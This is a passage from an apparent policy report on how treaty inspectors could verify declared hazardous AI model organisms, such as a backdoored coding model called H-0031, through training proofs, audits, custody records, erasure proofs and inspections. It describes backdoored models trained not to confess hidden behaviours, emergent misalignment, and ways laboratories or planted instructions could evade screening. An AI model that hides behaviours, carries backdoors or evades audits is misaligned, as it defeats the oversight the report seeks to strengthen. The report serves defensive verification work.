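| System | Model size (parameters) | Time to make a proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds per step, with one example per step | Under 4 seconds |
| Akgül and colleagues | Not reported | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step | Under 0.2 seconds for the whole run |
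| Liang and colleagues | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds per test text, main operations only | Under 0.5 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | 131 seconds per test text, main operations only | Under 0.5 seconds |

A proof is quick to check but slow to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) estimate in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one adapter step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. One reason is that the proofs use much larger whole numbers than AI chips are built to multiply. Another is the volume of intermediate values. For a model with seven billion parameters, a single step goes through about 2.9 terabytes of memory, and it fits on one chip only because the software handles the layers one at a time.

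Laboratory L could not use zkLoRA for H-0031 because its fine-tuning changed all the weights. If it had trained an adapter instead, proving 20,000 exercises one by one would have taken four to eight weeks on one chip, not counting the commitments. The certificate from Akgül and colleagues might be much quicker, but it is hard to tell without knowing the size of their model. For small research models, a proof makes sense only if the laboratory cannot let anyone repeat the training.

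A laboratory would also have to plan for the proof before training. The provers that Xia and colleagues measured convert the model to whole numbers or fixed decimals, so a proof would probably not apply to the exact weights that ordinary training produces. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the proof does not hide the training procedure, since the verifier needs it to check the proof, and companies often treat the procedure as a trade secret.

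Akgül and colleagues' method also lets a trainer prove that no data source exceeded a fixed quota. A treaty could use such quotas to cap the number of hazardous examples without anyone reading them, but someone would first have to label the examples honestly.

The method in *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) proves less but takes far less time, with reported proving times of under a second. An authority signs an approved dataset, and the proof ties the model to that dataset without going through each training step. If the inspectorate acted as the authority, it could confirm that the approved data had gone into the model. The proof guarantees that the model could not have reached its current state without those data, but it does not rule out that the model was also trained on other data.

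Liang and colleagues' method is useful for checking a different field of the declaration, but it would reveal nothing about how the laboratory trained the model. The laboratory commits to its weights before the inspectorate chooses test questions, so the laboratory can't adjust the model to suit them. It then proves the model's score without showing the weights. An inspector could use this to check that H-0031 scores no higher than Alder-7B on questions about weapons.

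### What a verified recipe leaves open

If the inspectorate repeats the declared training and gets exactly the declared weights, no undeclared step affected those weights. But the laboratory could still have trained a copy further on weapons data and saved the result as a separate file.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to detect hidden work in a data centre. A device hashes and timestamps all traffic between the data centre and the outside world, and the operator later has to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. This might catch an extra training step in a large monitored facility, but not one run on an unmonitored chip in a home or office.

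A laboratory could also design the declared code and data to fool an inspector who repeats only part of the training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists detecting this as an open problem. Even a full repeat would not expose a laboratory that had tried many random seeds and kept one that happened to give the model an extra fault. The inspectorate could make this harder by supplying part of the seed.

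Verifying a model's training data and method does not show that the data are harmless. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more broadly. The usual examples involve bad data, such as insecure code or harmful advice, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers have also produced the effect with harmless or unrelated data.

*Position* (2026), a critique of misalignment research, gives figures for two such cases. After a model was trained on aesthetic preferences, an AI judge rated 54 of its 918 coherent answers (5.9%) as misaligned. Training on preferences for toilet humour gave 4.5%. Other researchers had reported about 4% after training on deliberately bad code. The comparison is rough because, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* warns, such rates depend heavily on the model and the training setup. Still, an inspector reading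 a collection of aesthetic preferences would have no reason to flag any of them.

Automated screening does not solve the problem yet. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) has a language model rate a dataset on four factors that drive emergent misalignment and flag individual examples that would contribute to it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

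If the data are too sensitive for a foreign inspector to read, a trusted AI system could read them and report only its verdict. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that such systems were one to four years away, and warned that they would need to resist manipulation better. The laboratory supplies the data, so it could plant instructions in them to manipulate the system.

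With a small model, the inspectorate can repeat the training and test the resulting working copy of H-0031 as much as it likes, so it doesn't have to rely on reading the data. It would still find an undeclared backdoor only if somebody tried the right trigger.

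## Stated purpose and how far it can be tested

Purpose is the hardest field on the form to verify. An inspector who found every trigger in H-0031 would know what the model does, but not why Laboratory L wants it. A treaty would permit the model because the laboratory wants to use it to test whether two detection methods can find a backdoor. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the same reason for building such models, and adds that outsiders can build them to check a company's safety methods.

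### Things the law permits for some purposes only

The Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by its inspectorate, the OPCW, counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, research or protection, and keeps only types and quantities that fit that purpose. Chayes, Meselson and Smith call this the General Purpose Criterion in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*.

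Britain has applied a similar idea to AI. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, anyone who makes or possesses software adapted to generate child abuse images can go to prison for up to five years, though these sections did not take effect when the Act became law. The accused has a defence if they can prove they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Ministers also gain the power to name authorised testers, such as AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, according to the government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The government argues in a memorandum to the UK Parliament that developers need continuous testing to know when their safeguards fail.

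American rules on research with the most tightly controlled drugs require more detail. Under eCFR's *§ 1301.18 Research protocols*, a researcher must state the project's purpose, name each substance and give the amount needed.

The chemical and drug rules both use quantity as a test of purpose. A laboratory testing gas masks might need a few grams of sarin, but not several hundred kilograms. Quantity is much less useful for models, because a single copy is enough for almost any use. An inspector would have to look at how capable the model is, who runs it, how heavily they use it and for how long.

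### Controlled and prohibited research

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies less on purpose. It would restrict four kinds of work: better training methods for general-purpose AI, training methods that would work outside monitored facilities, chip manufacturing and chip design. Every member state would send a representative to a Research Controls division, which would decide which of this work is prohibited and which may continue as controlled research. The division would also answer researchers' questions about the boundary between the two. The United States and China could each veto its decisions.

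The draft defines restricted research mainly by its likely effect. A laboratory that found a much cheaper way to train general-purpose models would be doing restricted work even if it only wanted better test specimens. Where aims do matter, the draft presumes that a developer who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. The British Act also requires the accused to prove a good purpose, which makes the authorities' task easier.

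For hazardous research models, the Research Controls division would also have to decide which purposes are acceptable. It would face a great many small experiments and would need standard categories for most of them.

### What each type of model organism needs

*Three types of model organism*, a short online post, divides model organisms into worst-case, natural and constructed ones. The purpose of each type suggests roughly what size and lifetime an inspector should expect the model to have.

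| Type | Purpose | Size and ability to expect | How long the laboratory needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | To test a safety method on a case harder than the real one | Close to the models the method has to work on | Possibly years, if others use it as a benchmark |
| Natural | To show how a fault could arise in realistic training | Often small, but with many checkpoints | Until the analysis ends |
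| Constructed | To study how a model that has the fault behaves | Capable enough to act on its goal; ideally several models built in different ways | Until the comparison ends |

H-0031 is a worst-case model, since its makers hid the fault to see whether anyone could find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger example, in which the researchers trained 56 models from a 70-billion-parameter base model to test auditing tools. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and was further trained not to confess it. The researchers published the models for others to use, which is reasonable for a benchmark but makes it hard to set a deletion date.

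A reader of the post suggested another type, in which researchers try to give a model a dangerous ability to see how hard it is. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before releasing it. Such a model has to be as large as the one the company plans to release, but its purpose ends once the company decides whether to go ahead, so the retention date could be only weeks away.

Other readers disputed the boundaries, and one could not see how worst-case models differed from constructed ones. A laboratory could exploit this ambiguity by choosing the category with the loosest limits. The category is therefore only a starting point, and the laboratory should have to justify the size and retention date for the experiment it plans.

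### Why a test can contradict a purpose but not confirm it

Testing a file cannot confirm its owner's purpose, because an honest laboratory and a criminal one may hold identical copies. A test can still provide evidence against a stated purpose, because a purpose implies things that an inspector can check. If Laboratory L is testing detection methods, as it claims, H-0031 should contain a backdoor and someone should be running detection methods on it. If neither is true, the laboratory needs to explain why. Finding both would be consistent with the stated purpose, but the laboratory may have arranged them for the inspection.

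Suppose that 100 out of 2,000 laboratories lie about their purpose. An honest laboratory passes a certain check 95% of the time, and a lying one, which has prepared for it, passes 80% of the time:

- passed: 1,805 honest and 80 lying, so 4.2% of those that passed are lying
- failed: 95 honest and 20 lying, so 17% of those that failed are lying

Passing the check barely changes the original 5% probability that a laboratory is dishonest. Failing more than triples it, but most laboratories that fail are still honest, so a failed check is a good reason to ask questions but weak grounds for an accusation.

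Models that have been described honestly do fail such checks. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 of the smaller, 14-billion-parameter AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to elicit that behaviour, and clearly more often than the original model did. Seven passed. An inspector using the same standard would have doubted the declared purpose of the other six, although their makers had described them in good faith.

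### Does the model fit the purpose?

One check is whether the model has abilities that its purpose doesn't need. But expecting a backdoored coding model to be good at code and little else would penalise good research. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to train your model organism* that a model organism should keep its base model's general abilities, because results from a damaged model may not apply to real ones. They re-examined 80 published model organisms trained to follow a hidden rule. On average, these scored 14% below the base model on a test of conversation. Most of the loss disappeared when Wang and colleagues retrained them by a gentler method.

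It is therefore better to compare H-0031 with its base model, Alder-7B. Discussing chemistry equally well means nothing, but if H-0031 is much better at chemistry, the laboratory has taught it something that a study of coding backdoors does not need. Scher includes unexplained gains in ability among his possible ways to verify research limits, but says that measured performance can only show that further investigation is needed.

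A model may also have a hidden behaviour that its purpose does not need, and this is harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent investigate each AuditBench model and make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the agent could only converse with the model, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best extra tool raised this to 58%, but helped little with the models that were hardest to audit. An inspector's agent finding nothing undeclared in H-0031 would therefore be only weak evidence that nothing was there.

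Kane and colleagues may have found a way to look for a hidden behaviour without knowing its trigger. The inspector would guess a behaviour, such as inserting flaws into code, and fine-tune first H-0031 and then Alder-7B on a few hundred blatant examples of it. Each run would change only a small random share of the trainable weights, typically 3 to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour tends to learn it more easily under this restriction. In tests on five pairs of small models, ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish the model with a hidden behaviour from its harmless twin, but this method distinguished them in all five pairs.

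Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. The inspector also has to guess the right behaviour, or at least a related one, though it is easier to guess that a coding model might insert flaws than to guess which company's name triggers them.

An inspector could also check whether the model is larger than the experiment requires, but published practice offers little guidance. Researchers evaluate auditing tools both on models with one or two billion parameters, including some of the model organisms that Wang and colleagues studied, and on the main AuditBench models, which have 70 billion. A laboratory can defend almost any size by saying that its results should apply to the strongest commercial models. The treaty could borrow from the drug rules and require the laboratory to explain why a smaller model would not do, which would put even a weak explanation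 on record.

### Does the work fit the plan?

An inspector can learn more from how the laboratory uses the model, provided it has kept honest logs. Suppose Laboratory L plans to run two detection methods on three checkpoints, with 10,000 prompts each and 500 tokens per prompt:

2 × 3 × 10,000 × 500 = 30 million tokens

If the logs record 3 billion tokens spread evenly over a year's working days, the laboratory is probably using H-0031 as a product. If they record none, it may not be doing the experiment.

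But heavy use can be legitimate. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their investigating agent 16 times on each of 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools, or 11,648 investigations. The agent wrote about 25,000 tokens per investigation, or some 290 million in total, nearly all of it to expose misbehaviour. The logs of this work might look like a large-scale attempt at misuse to someone who had not read the plan. Logs also cover only the machines the laboratory admits to using.

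The last check is whether the laboratory reported results. The plan for H-0031 should produce detection rates, which the laboratory could report to the inspectorate even if no journal published them. Missing results are weak evidence of cheating, since researchers often abandon projects, but a laboratory that declared ten models over three years and reported nothing would warrant an inspection.

Together, these checks force a dishonest laboratory to do some real research as cover. This takes little time for a small model such as H-0031, which trained in about a quarter of an hour. A laboratory that ran the declared experiment on one machine and used a copy of the model on another to sabotage a competitor's software would pass every check described here.

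### Registration, review, records and signatures

Inspectors need a plan to compare the work with, and the plan is more useful if the laboratory files it before starting. Scher sees pre-registration mainly as a way to stop researchers from breaking the rules by accident. It would also leave deliberate violators with fewer excuses. If prohibited work took place, either the authorities had misjudged the plan or the researcher had evaded registration, which is itself a flagrant violation. The main difficulty is that nobody can reliably predict what research will lead to.

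Reviewing every plan before work starts would also cause delays. When an American researcher applies to work with one of the most restricted drugs, the FDA has 21 days to review a laboratory study before it advises the Drug Enforcement Administration. That wait would be too long for a small fine-tuning experiment. For routine categories, the laboratory could file the plan and start the same day, and the inspectorate could review a sample later. Only the more dangerous categories, such as models fine-tuned for weapons tasks, would need approval first.

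Under pre-publication review, researchers would submit their results at the end of a project, and the authorities would check, perhaps with automated classifiers, that the work was not restricted. Scher cites American laws that keep nuclear weapons designs and some patent applications secret. He acknowledges that computer scientists often work semi-publicly, for instance by posting code as they write it, and would have to stop doing so in high-risk areas. The review could keep dangerous methods from spreading, but it would do less to test a stated purpose, because a laboratory would not submit work it wanted to hide.

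Under a record-keeping rule, laboratories would keep meeting notes, code changes and computing records, and hand over selected ones on request. Scher expects laboratories to accept this more readily than having full-time on-site auditors, but thinks it provides weaker evidence. For H-0031, the most useful records would be ordinary ones, such as messages in which researchers argue about why a detection method failed. Someone could forge two years of such messages, particularly with AI, but would have to keep them consistent with the code and the logs.

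Scher's cheapest measure is a signed statement from several employees, perhaps five or more from different divisions, that no restricted research is under way or planned. It is based on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires American chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts personally, with criminal penalties for lying. Scher thinks such statements would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. A university group may not have five divisions, or even five people who know what a model is for. But in a large company, declaring a false purpose would require several people to risk prosecution, and any of them could later report it.

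Of these measures, pre-registration does the most to make a purpose testable, because the laboratory cannot later change its plan to fit what an inspector found. The inspector can compare the laboratory's records with that plan.

### Narrow and broad statements

How much a plan helps depends on how Laboratory L words it. A broad purpose statement for H-0031 might read:

> Research into the safety of coding models.

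A narrow one might read:

> The project will measure how often methods A and B find the planted backdoor in three checkpoints of H-0031, using up to 60,000 prompts on computers with no internet connection. University U will repeat the tests on the final checkpoint. The results are due by 31 March 2028.

An inspector could find almost nothing that would contradict the broad statement, but an internet connection, a much larger number of prompts, a copy at a third institution or a missing report would contradict the narrow one. The narrow statement also explains why University U has a copy and why the laboratory needs the model until the summer of 2028.

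Narrow statements of purpose have drawbacks. They reveal which safeguards a laboratory doubts, which may help an attacker. They are also easy to breach by accident, for example when a researcher tries a method the statement doesn't cover. And a cheat can write a narrow statement as easily as anyone else, although keeping to it takes more effort.

A reasonable compromise would be for the laboratory to declare specifically whatever affects the danger, such as the model's abilities, users, connection to other networks and the end date. It could describe its scientific methods more broadly, for example as "methods for detecting backdoors". The inspector would be somewhat less able to catch a sham experiment, but honest researchers would breach their declarations much less often.

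### When the purpose changes

Even a carefully worded purpose may become outdated, because researchers often learn what a model is good for only after they have built it. Sheshadri and colleagues published the AuditBench models in February 2026 to compare auditing tools. By November, Kane and colleagues were using seven of the models to test a method that was not one of those tools. If the original declaration had listed the permitted tools, this useful work would have breached it. Similarly, Laboratory L might discover that H-0031 also sabotages code for companies nobody mentioned in training, and want to find out why.

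Regulators usually let researchers amend their plans. The DEA allows researchers studying restricted drugs to change an approved protocol or add a supplementary one. Scher and colleagues' draft has a quicker procedure for large training runs, in which the technical body approves a set of small changes in advance and the developer reports each change as it is made. For H-0031, the changes approved in advance could include more prompts and other detection methods. Giving the model to a new holder or connecting it to the internet should need approval first, and an entirely new purpose should need a new entry.

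A laboratory could use amendments to excuse work after the fact, so the date of each one matters. An inspector should give an amendment as much weight as the original plan if Laboratory L files it before starting the new line of work, but little weight if Laboratory L files it the day after an inspector asks about strange log entries. Inspectors should also look closely at repeated extensions of the retention date, which a laboratory could use to keep a dangerous model long after the experiment has ended.

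## Holders, copies and retention dates

A retention date limits Laboratory L only if an inspector can find out who has copies of H-0031 and what happened to each. The declaration lists seven files, six at the laboratory and one at University U. An inspector can easily check that those seven exist, but it is much harder to check that there are no others.

### Why a list of holders is not a count of copies

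Inspectors can weigh physical stocks. The OPCW (2025) reports that by July 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of 70,493.640 tonnes of declared Category 1 chemical weapons, the most dangerous class. The total includes 2.913 tonnes that states had withdrawn for permitted purposes. If a state had secretly removed ten tonnes from a declared stock, the rest would have weighed ten tonnes less than declared. Copying H-0031, however, leaves the original unchanged, so there is no shortfall for inspectors to find.

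Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, use a locked safe to show how returning a physical object differs from returning a file. If Alice lends Bob the safe but not the key, and Bob returns it, she knows that he can never read what is inside. If she sends him an encrypted file instead, its return gives her no such assurance, because he may have kept a copy.

University U therefore counts as one holder whether it has one copy of H-0031 or fifty. The best way to limit the number of copies is to avoid sending files at all. The *Summary* (2026) of verification work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) similarly says that monitoring every copy of a deployed model is difficult but may be possible if developers can secure the weights in a few data centres. Rather than receive a copy, University U could run its tests on the laboratory's computers,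 but its researchers would have to travel there because those machines have no internet connection. The laboratory could also watch the tests, which would make them less independent.

### What a custody record contains

If the university does need its own copy, someone has to keep a record of where it is. The EU's Code of Practice already requires companies to keep part of this record. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the Code requires an internal registry of every device and location that stores an unreleased model's weights. Companies must also prevent unauthorised copying to devices they do not manage, and regularly inspect their sites for unauthorised people and equipment. A treaty would require holders to share the registry with the inspectorate, which would have to guard it well because a thief could use it to find the weights.

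For the university's copy of H-0031, the record might read:

- File: final checkpoint, with its hash.
- Responsible person: the head of the testing group.
- Location: encrypted disk 14, locked room B.
- Received: 3 May 2027, on a disk carried by courier; both sides signed the transfer notice.
- Backups and cloud copies: none.
- Access: a log of who opened the file, when, and how much data they copied.
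- Delete by: 30 June 2028.

The laboratory would file the transfer notice before sending the disk. The university would hash the file on arrival, confirm that the hash matched, and sign the same notice. The courier's disk is also a copy, so the notice should record who wiped it.

Backups are easy to forget because software makes them automatically and often keeps old versions for months. If the university's backups expired after 90 days, it would have to delete the working file by 1 April 2028 for every copy to be gone by 30 June. Cloud providers commonly keep several copies of each file on different machines, and customers cannot see or count these copies. The record would have to name the provider and state how long it keeps deleted files.

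The access log is useful only if the holder cannot alter it without detection. An article in War on the Rocks proposes that national laws require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to produce tamper-evident records, which a joint secretariat would compare with inventories of chips. The holder could link the log's entries by hash, as in Perry and Zhukov's warhead records. But the log would not record access by an administrator who removed the disk and read it on another machine.

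### Matching two holders' reports

When two parties report the same transfer, the inspectorate can compare their reports without visiting either. The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, does this every year. For 2023, states declared 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals, the group that includes sarin. Both sender and receiver declared 28 of them, and only the receiver declared the other. Discrepancies were much more common in the larger trade in less dangerous chemicals, where the OPCW reported them in 567 of 807 transfers above the declaration threshold, or 70%.

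The difference probably has a lot to do with how states report. They notify the inspectorate of each Schedule 1 transfer but declare annual totals for the other chemicals. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* defines a discrepancy as a mismatch between the importer's and the exporter's totals. Hashes would let an inspectorate match models file by file instead of comparing totals.

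Suppose that at the end of 2027 the laboratory and the university report the following about H-0031:

| File | Laboratory L's report | University U's report |
|---|---|---|
| Final checkpoint | Sent on 3 May | Received on 3 May; hash matches |
| Backup of the final checkpoint | No record | One, with a cloud provider |
| Second checkpoint | Never sent | Received on 9 September; hash matches |

With the laboratory's own six files, that makes nine instead of seven. The cloud backup is probably an accident, but it breaches the declared security level, which rules out an internet connection. The second checkpoint is more worrying. An inspector would ask for the laboratory's access log for early September. If it records a researcher copying 14 gigabytes on the 8th, somebody probably just forgot to send the notice. If it records no such copy, either someone bypassed the log or the university got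 the file from a third party.

The inspector would know about both problems only because the university reported them. If the university had listed just the final checkpoint, the two reports would have agreed. Comparing reports catches mistakes and lies by one party, but not collusion or a copy on a student's laptop that neither party knows about.

Holders also need a way to report copies they find later. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* records that, under the chemical weapons rules, states have 180 days to declare old weapons after discovering them. That is too long for a file somebody could copy in a minute. The five days that START I allowed for reporting changes would be more suitable.

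### Proving that a holder still has a file

An inspector can check that a holder still has a file without taking a copy. *Recurring Contingent Service Payment* (2022) describes one way to do this, which treats each block of the file as a number m:

1. Before the holder stores the file, the inspectorate's software picks a secret number α and a secret random number r for each block. It gives each block a tag, t = αm + r, which the holder stores beside the file.
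2. Later, the inspector picks some blocks at random and sends a random multiplier v for each.
3. The holder multiplies each chosen block and its tag by v, and returns two sums: B = Σvm and T = Σvt.
4. The inspector accepts if T = αB + Σvr.

Suppose α is 3, the blocks are 5 and 7, and their random numbers are 2 and 4. The tags are then 17 and 25. If the multipliers are 2 and 1, the holder returns B = 17 and T = 59, and the inspector confirms that 3 × 17 + 8 = 59. Real systems use very large numbers, so a holder that has lost a block has almost no chance of guessing an answer that passes.

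This is a proof of possession. If 1% of the blocks were missing, a check of 460 random blocks would detect the loss about 99% of the time, but it would usually miss the loss of only one or two blocks. A proof of retrievability protects against such small losses. *Keyword-Based Delegable Proofs of Storage* (2017) explains that the file's owner first adds redundancy, so that the holder can lose a few blocks and still rebuild the whole file. Part of the file would become unrecoverable only if the holder lost many blocks, and a random check would almost certainly detect that.

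A holder could pass these proofs without having the file itself by fetching the blocks from somewhere else. *Deconstructing Blockchains* (2019) describes a system that discourages this by requiring frequent, unpredictable access to the file, which takes longer if the file is elsewhere. An inspector could similarly set a time limit for answers.

Other versions cover several copies of the same file, and *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) mentions one such version. Each copy has to be scrambled differently, because otherwise a holder with one copy could answer as if it had them all.

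A complete stock of sarin is good evidence that none was stolen, but proof that a laboratory still holds H-0031 is no evidence against theft, because a thief would copy the model and leave the original in place. Proofs of possession are more useful for checking that a laboratory has kept what it promised to keep, such as the checkpoints and training data that an inspector may want to examine later.

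### Proving that a device is empty

In a proof of secure erasure, the inspector fills a device with random data and checks that the data is all there, which leaves no room for the model. In the simplest protocol in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024), the inspector sends as much random data as the memory can hold, then asks for randomly chosen blocks of it and times each answer.

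The device must not be able to pass the random data to a second computer and fetch the answers from there, because it could then keep the model. Most earlier protocols therefore assumed that the device was isolated, for example in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Bursuc and colleagues need only assume that any second computer is too far away for its answers to arrive in time.

The inspector also has to know the device's actual memory capacity, because a disk sold as one terabyte but built with two could pass the test with the model still on it. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) calls this kind of deletion limited because it depends on a bound on memory.

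So far, researchers have developed these protocols for cheap connected devices. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested seven of them on three small chips with 138 to 440 kilobytes of memory. All were feasible, though slow devices took several seconds. None was best in every setting, and some could guarantee the erasure of only part of the memory. In one example, with 8 kilobytes and 71 timed questions, the guarantee covered 90%. If a protocol left a tenth of a one-terabyte disk unaccounted for, that space could hold seven copies of H-0031.

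Solid-state disks are another difficulty because they can keep old data where ordinary software does not reach. The most reliable check is to read every physical block, but *Security of IoT Device* (2022) calls this far too slow and expensive in practice. Gil-Pons and colleagues also say their kind of erasure is meant to remove malicious software, not to defeat advanced forensic recovery. For a few disks, an inspector would do better to watch someone shred them.

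Even after a thorough wipe, an inspector can establish only that disk 14 no longer contains H-0031, not that no other copy exists. *Proving Erasure* (2019) explains that nobody can detect the copying of ordinary data, so a holder cannot prove that it did not make a secret backup.

Quantum information is an exception, because in general nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. In Broadbent and Islam's scheme, the recipient of an encrypted message proves deletion by measuring it in a way that destroys the information needed to read it. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduces the number of quantum bits needed for schemes with the strongest standard guarantee, to slightly more than one per ordinary bit of a long message. But H-0031 has 112 billion bits, so somebody would have to preserve at least that many quantum bits until the retention date.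 The scheme would also protect only a copy that nobody had decrypted. To run the model in the usual way, the laboratory would need ordinary weights, which it could copy.

### How long to keep a model

Storing a model costs too little to give a laboratory a reason to delete it, but the longer the laboratory keeps it, the more chances a thief has to steal it. If each of the two sites had a 1% chance per year of losing a copy to theft, the chance of at least one theft would be about 4% over two years and 18% over ten.

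Researchers and inspectors may need the model later. Six of the 13 AuditBench models that Kane and colleagues screened did not show their documented behaviour clearly enough to pass. If the makers had deleted the models after publishing their own results, nobody could have discovered this.

A stored copy also helps when a suspicious file turns up on the internet. If somebody has compressed or altered the file, its hash will not match H-0031's, and the fingerprints described earlier may not distinguish H-0031 from a harmless descendant of Alder-7B. An investigator could compare the file's weights with H-0031's, but only if someone had kept a copy of H-0031.

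The laboratory and the inspectorate have three main options when the retention date arrives.

For a witnessed deletion, an inspector hashes each of the seven files to confirm that it is a copy of H-0031, watches the disks being destroyed, and signs a certificate. This ends the risk from those copies but also prevents anyone from replicating the research. The laboratory has to destroy the training data too, since a thief could use it to rebuild the model.

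**Sealed storage under two keys.** The laboratory encrypts one copy in front of an inspector and destroys the rest. It then splits the encryption key K into two parts. The inspectorate receives a random string K₂, and the laboratory keeps

K₁ = K ⊕ K₂

The sign ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. Neither part alone reveals anything about K, so both sides have to agree before anyone can open the file. The laboratory can show with a proof of possession that the sealed file is still intact. When nobody needs it any more, the inspectorate destroys K₂, which makes the file unreadable unless someone kept a copy of the key or later breaks the encryption. The arrangement depends on the inspector having seen every copy at the start.

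One option is for the laboratory to delete the weights and the inspectorate to keep only a hash and a fingerprint, a record too small to rebuild them. That is enough to recognise an exact copy. To recognise altered copies, the inspectorate could also store the differences between H-0031 and Alder-7B at a million random positions, about two megabytes in all. If a file leaked, the inspectorate could calculate the cosine similarity between those differences and the file's own differences from Alder-7B at the same positions. An unrelated model would typically score within about 0.001 of zero, and a lightly altered copy close to 1. Reordering the weights could defeat the comparison unless the investigator managed to undo the reordering. The record also couldn't be used to repeat an experiment.

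For H-0031, witnessed deletion while keeping the small record looks best, since the model is cheap to make and a later researcher could build a similar one. Sealed storage makes more sense for a model whose fault emerged by accident, because repeating the training might not reproduce the fault. A model fine-tuned for weapons tasks should have an early deletion date unless there is a specific reason to keep it.

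*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests several ways to limit the storage of sensitive data, such as keeping it for only a few days or letting the verifier pick a random sample from a list of hashes. In the wider study with 600 checkpoints, the inspectorate could choose 12 for sealed storage and let the laboratory delete the other 588. The laboratory would not know beforehand which checkpoints would be chosen, so it could not prepare only those for inspection.

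A model's records should outlast the model. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to keep old versions of their model documentation until ten years after the model reaches the market, according to an unofficial copy of the Code that Alexander Zacherl maintains. A treaty could require custody records to be kept at least as long, because a stolen copy may surface years after the laboratory deleted its own.

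### Models that are already public

Recording holders, copies and retention dates does not work for a model that anyone can download. Sheshadri and colleagues released their 56 AuditBench models, built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, along with versions based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. They also released the training data and the software that produced the models. If an inspectorate ordered everyone to delete them, the hosting site could take down its files but could not delete copies on other people's disks. Anyone with the data could also train a replacement, and one of the two training methods used only 6,000 example conversations for each behaviour.

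Many models like AuditBench's are already public. Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 80 published model organisms, and hobbyists regularly post models that don't refuse requests. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that free software now runs compressed models on home computers, where cloud providers can't monitor them, and doubts that one country's restrictions could contain models so easy to copy. Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative about dangerous biological data, similarly thinks that removing public data is unlikely to work, and recommends controlling access to data that nobody has generated yet.

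The register could still list public models with their hash, fingerprint, publisher and release date, and with "public" in place of the holders and the retention date. People who only downloaded such a model would not have to file anything. If an inspector found one of the AuditBench models on a university's disk, they could look up its hash and immediately see that the model was public.

That exemption would let a laboratory escape its custody duties by publishing the model. The EU's Code has the same weakness, since a company's duty to protect the weights ends when it releases them. A treaty would therefore need to require approval before anyone released a listed model. Gomes objects to such restrictions when they offer no alternative, because users then turn to channels that nobody oversees. The inspectorate could reduce that problem by offering researchers supervised access to models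 it did not want released. It would probably approve the release of most of AuditBench, since the base models are public and many of the behaviours are mild. It should refuse to approve the release of a model fine-tuned for weapons tasks, because it could never recall the copies.

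## Comparing declarations with what is actually held

Suppose a state has declared 200 hazardous research models, including H-0031, at a few dozen laboratories and universities. Inspectors would have to check that each entry matches what the holder has, then search for undeclared models. The checking mostly requires travel and arithmetic. The search is much harder, partly because most of the published tools are designed for data centres with thousands of chips.

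### An inspection step by step

An inspection of the declared models could run as follows:

1. The state commits to a secret random number. The inspectorate announces a number of its own, the state reveals the one it committed to, and a program combines the two to draw 50 of the 200 entries. Neither side can steer the draw.
2. Inspectors visit the holders at short notice and ask for every file listed in the chosen entries.
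3. A machine that both sides trust computes the hash of each file.
4. The inspectors compare the hashes with the declaration, and look into any that differ.
5. On a few of the models, they run tests to see whether the model behaves as described.

The choice of machine in step 3 matters because a laboratory could program its own computer to print the declared hash regardless of what was on the disk, and an inspector's computer could secretly store a copy of the weights. One solution is for the inspectors to bring two identical machines. The laboratory picks one to take apart and the inspectors use the other, which stays in the building afterwards.

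At one gigabyte a second, hashing a 14-gigabyte file takes 14 seconds, so Laboratory L's six copies of H-0031 would take less than a minute and a half. Even if all 200 entries had seven 14-gigabyte files each, one machine could hash them all in under five and a half hours. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes and takes about 33 minutes. Inspectors should therefore hash every declared file at each site they visit. They need the random draw to decide which sites to visit and which models to test.

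The tests can expose a false description that a matching hash alone would not, but they are slower because somebody has to design them and interpret the results. For H-0031, an inspector would give the model several hundred coding tasks, half of them mentioning the trigger company, and count the security flaws in each half.

### How many entries to check

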